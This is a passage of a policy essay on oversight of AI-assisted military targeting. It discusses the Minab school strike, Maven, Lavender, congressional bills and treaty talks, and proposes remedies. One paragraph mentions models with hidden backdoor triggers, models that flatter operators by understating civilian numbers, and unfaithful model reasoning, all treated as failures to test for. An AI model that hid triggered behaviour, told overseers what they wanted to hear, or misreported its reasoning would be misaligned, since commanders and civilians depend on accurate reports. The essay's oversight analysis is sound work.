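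The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is more specific. It would require that people be able to supervise a system and intervene, that the system keep records of "target selection data and logic", and that it be tested under realistic conditions. The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures and near misses. An army can learn from a wrong target that someone caught in time. A law that combined the House's scope with the Senate's duties would probably cover Maven's role in nominating targets.

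The committee also adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly to stop the Pentagon from removing humans from the kill chain (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The amendment would be a useful safeguard against future autonomous weapons, but it would not require the human to know anything about the target.

None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's bill, citing the war with Iran and the bill's cost. In October, negotiators were still working on a final text.

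Both versions try to force the release of the Minab investigation. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of finishing it. But The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that investigators had nearly finished months earlier, while the Pentagon still called the inquiry ongoing. The Pentagon could easily avoid the House deadline by leaving the report unfinished, so a deadline counted from the day of the strike would be harder to avoid.

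Investigators found that the causes included flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. In July, more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified account and a plan of specific corrections (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Such a plan would help outsiders check later whether the Pentagon had made the corrections, even if it withheld every name.

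### International rules

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. On 21 November 2026, its review conference in Geneva gave experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions need consensus, so any one of the 128 member states can block them (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

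The ICRC regretted the result and urged states to act on an October resolution from a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

Even a binding treaty might not cover Lavender or Maven, because the talks in Geneva concern weapons that attack without anyone approving the strike (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) say diplomats could add decision support systems to those talks, start a separate process, or make no special rules for them. They think the evidence could justify any of the three. Adding decision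 support to the Geneva talks would save time at first, but the same few countries could then block progress on both subjects.

Other international commitments cover decision support, but they are weak. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI. States that endorse it promise auditable methods, testing throughout a system's life, and training against automation bias, but these promises are not legally binding, and nobody inspects whether states keep them. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed, in resolution 79/239, that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life. The 2024 REAIM summit on responsible military AI, held in Seoul, produced a "Blueprint for Action". At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present endorsed the closing document, and the United States and China did not.

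The European Union's AI Act is binding and requires automatic logs and human oversight for high-risk systems. But it does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company could therefore have to produce more documentation for software that screens job applicants than for software that screens people for an air strike.

### Seven remedies and five failures

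Sources reported that at Minab the school's entry was outdated, an analyst's note did not get through, and commanders overrode warnings. In Gaza, they reported that Lavender's threshold was lowered and that reviews took 20 seconds. These failures are specific enough to test proposals against, and the table shows what each remedy would probably have done.

| Remedy | Stale entry | Note in another tool | Ignored warning | Lowered threshold | Nominal review |
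|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner for each stage | May prevent | Prevents if someone owns the link | Discourages | Prevents if the owner refuses | Discourages |
| Record for every target | Shows its age | Little effect | Exposes later | Exposes later | Exposes later |
| Expiry date that blocks a strike | Likely catches | May catch | Prevents | No effect | Little effect |
| Judgement before seeing the score | Little effect | No effect | No effect | Reveals | Helps, given time |
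| Tests of the whole chain | May catch | Likely catches | May reveal | Reveals | Reveals |
| Independent check with a power to stop | Likely catches | May catch | Prevents | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |
| Pause and audit after grave harm | Later strikes only | Later strikes only | Later strikes only | Later strikes only | Later strikes only |

### Owners and records

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the military to name one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each attack that relies on AI-generated targets. That would give victims' families someone to question, but fixing faults such as an outdated database entry requires a named person responsible for each stage. The collection manager would answer for the age of the images, a senior developer for the model's test results, and the validating officer for the review.

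American target databases have had something similar for years, because each record belongs to a "responsible producer". But that producer is an office, and at Minab it could not correct a record using a note it never received. Somebody therefore also has to be responsible for the links between systems.

The Pentagon already assigns responsibility for approvals when it wants to speed them up. In a September 2026 memo on defences against drones, Hegseth ordered that every approval hurdle have a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for taking disputes higher. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The same procedure could apply to warnings about targets. An analyst's doubt would go to a named officer with a deadline, and a commander who overrode it would have to sign an explanation.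 Few officers would want to sign their names to "expediency", the reason two sources gave for the approvals before Minab.

A provenance record would let an investigator check what the owners did. For each claim in a target file, the software would store the source, the date of the evidence, the version of any model that processed it, the score and threshold, and what the human did next. The entry for the shed might show a satellite image from 3 May, a score of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80, and an analyst who accepted the result after 40 seconds. The record should keep the date of the evidence separate from the date of the last edit, because otherwise a clerk who corrects a spelling mistake could make a ten-year-old observation look new.

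Such a record would be most useful after a strike, and would rarely stop one by itself. In the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, for example, Central Command could not say whether he died in one of the strikes that Maven had supported. The Pentagon already requires similar records from its own teams when they use AI to write software. Under rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, these teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must also treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve changes that affect safety.

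Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose keeping the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They ask for "faithful" reasoning. This condition matters because a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what produced its recommendation. An investigator should therefore also keep the inputs and run the same model on them again.

Storing all this costs little compared with a missile. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a complete record could reveal an informant or show an enemy how to avoid detection. An army could keep the records classified and give access to an inspector outside the chain of command, who would publish totals, such as how many strikes relied on AI and how many hit the wrong target. Staff may also be less candid in their notes if they expect an investigator to read them. But without such records and an outside inspector, the public has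 to depend on anonymous officers and leaks, as it has for Gaza.

### Expiry dates that block a strike

American commands can already limit the age of the intelligence behind a target. Minab suggests that flagging old intelligence is not enough, because commanders can still approve the target. An expiry date would have to lock the target until somebody had looked at recent evidence. Anyone who looked again at the Minab site might also have noticed the change that the analyst had noted.

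The right period depends on how quickly the facts change. If a share d of the entries becomes wrong each week and the army wants at least a share r to be right, it has to recheck every t weeks, where:

t = ln(r) / ln(1 − d)

If 5% of people move each week and 90% of addresses must be correct, an address should expire after about two weeks. A naval base changes far more slowly, so a year might be reasonable for its buildings. These figures hold only if every entry was right at the start. The officer who misplaced the Belgrade directorate had done so recently, so an expiry date would have helped only if the recheck had included how he found the building.

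No-strike entries also need rechecking, but they must never lapse automatically. A hospital should stay on the no-strike list, however old the entry is, until somebody has confirmed that the hospital is gone.

The main drawback is the time it would take analysts. The United States struck about 500 targets a day in the first four days of the war with Iran. If a fresh look at each target took 15 minutes, about 16 analysts working eight-hour shifts would be needed to cover the 125 hours of work a day. This assumes that recent images exist, which clouds or air defences may prevent, and some buildings would take much longer to check. But when the target is a fixed building, the delay is usually unlikely to mean losing it.

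### Blind review and tests of the whole chain

A reviewer who judges first would open the evidence without the model's score, choose "military", "civilian" or "cannot tell", and write down a reason. The software would then show the score, and a second reviewer would settle any disagreement. The army has to mix in files that the model rejected, because reviewers who receive only files it has marked can guess its answer.

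At half an hour per person, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would have needed 18.5 days to review the 37,000 people that officers said Lavender had marked. Adding an equal number of unmarked files would have increased that to 37 days. That is a long time in a war, and some of the intelligence would have gone out of date before anyone acted on it, but the army could have reviewed the names properly over several weeks. It would also have noticed the effects of a lower threshold, because reviewers would have started rejecting more of the marked names.

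Blind review, in which the reviewer reads the official record without seeing the score, would probably not have saved the school in Minab, because the record listed the building as belonging to the navy.

Tests of the whole chain would be more likely to find that sort of failure. A tester could plant a note about an invented building in the analyst's tool and see whether it reached the target file. If the two systems had no connection, one note would be enough to show it. If the link lost a tenth of notes, 30 notes would give a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one loss. The tester would repeat the test after any change to a model or threshold, and would include reviewers working at wartime speed.

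Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold note that the defence act for 2026 already requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. But tests of single models would miss a broken link between two databases. Tests should also cover failures that have not yet happened in a known strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several from experiments, such as models that behave normally until an enemy's hidden trigger appears, and models that tell operators what they want to hear. The latter might underestimate the number of civilians near a target that a commander clearly wants to hit.

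### A power to stop the strike

The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had no formal way to stop the strike. An independent civilian-harm team would receive such doubts and could put a target on hold. The team would report to someone other than the commander who wants the strike. Only a more senior commander could lift the hold, and would have to give a signed reason.

The team would need sources that the target file did not draw on. The Minab school had a public website with pictures of its pupils and was visible in satellite images, so this check would very likely have caught the mistake. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could do part of this work by comparing each target with public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review.

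Palantir already sells something similar, the Collateral Concern Check Framework, which searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The search always includes the no-strike list, and users can add other data, such as phone locations or reports from aid workers. That data could compensate for an outdated no-strike list. But users choose which data to add, the radius and the number of checks, so a hurried unit could choose settings that find very little. The independent team should control those settings.

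The strongest objection to a power to stop a strike is that it can lead to deaths. David Deptula, a retired general who led the early air operations in Afghanistan, recalls that restrictive rules led to a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He also says planners told him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. But he attributes that delay to a demand for certainty that no civilian would suffer. Checking whether a building is a school is a much smaller task and could often take minutes.

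Waiting can also turn out well. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, then an F-16 pilot, decided not to bomb gunmen who were firing on an American convoy from inside an Afghan town. The convoy was not taking serious losses, and a better-suited gunship arrived 15 minutes later. A crew under effective fire may not have 15 minutes, so a hold on dynamic targets would need an exception for immediate self-defence.

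### A pause after grave harm

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a rule borrowed loosely from software engineering. Some companies stop releasing new features when a service has failed too often, until engineers have fixed the cause. Under Hudson's rule, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the relevant AI system in comparable missions. Independent reviewers would then examine the data and approvals, and the government would explain publicly what the system had done.

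The rule could not have saved the children in Minab, who died on the first day of the war, but it might have protected people later. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry pointed to American responsibility, and the bombing continued for another month. If investigators could reach that view in five days, the Pentagon could also have stopped using old records for fixed buildings within a week.

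Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so pausing all use of it would nearly have stopped the campaign. Staff would also have gone back to slower tools, which produce errors too. "Comparable missions" could instead mean only strikes on buildings whose function was identified from an old database entry, so attacks on missile launchers that a drone could see would continue.

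An army would have to define grave harm in advance, for example as any strike on a school or hospital, or as ten civilian deaths. Without a definition, commanders would argue over each case while the strikes went on. An enemy might fake evidence to trigger a pause, which is a reason to let the independent team judge the evidence quickly. The rule would also fail if nobody checked for harm, and officers said nobody did after strikes on junior suspects in Gaza.

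### Who gets the time that software saves

Military officers and suppliers argue that better software can make targeting faster and more careful. In the new targeting doctrine, the Joint Staff expects AI to compare data from several platforms and help verify information. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports congressional oversight but worries that controls will cause missed opportunities if lawmakers are slow to relax them as the software improves.

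By Sankar's account, planning 1,000 strikes with Maven takes four hours of work instead of about 4,000 (50 people working ten eight-hour days). The army could spend fifteen more minutes checking each target and use only 250 hours, or about 6% of the time saved. Even if the real saving were half as large, the extra checks would take only about an eighth of it.

But the Pentagon wants to use much of that time to move faster. The new doctrine presents a faster "tempo of operations" as a benefit of AI. Deptula expects a war with China to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day and thinks tools for protecting civilians would not apply there. He argues that the important targets would be commanders in deep bunkers, far from civilians. Some bunkers may be far from civilians, but a list of 10,000 targets would also include ports, bridges and buildings whose records are old. A defence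 official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that relying on speed puts civilians at much higher risk.

An army could require the longest checks for buildings whose function is uncertain and let crews attack a tank column after a much shorter check. Its rules would also have to reserve time for these checks, for example by capping the number of files each reviewer handles per day. Otherwise, a commander who needs more targets can use every hour the software saves to approve more of them.
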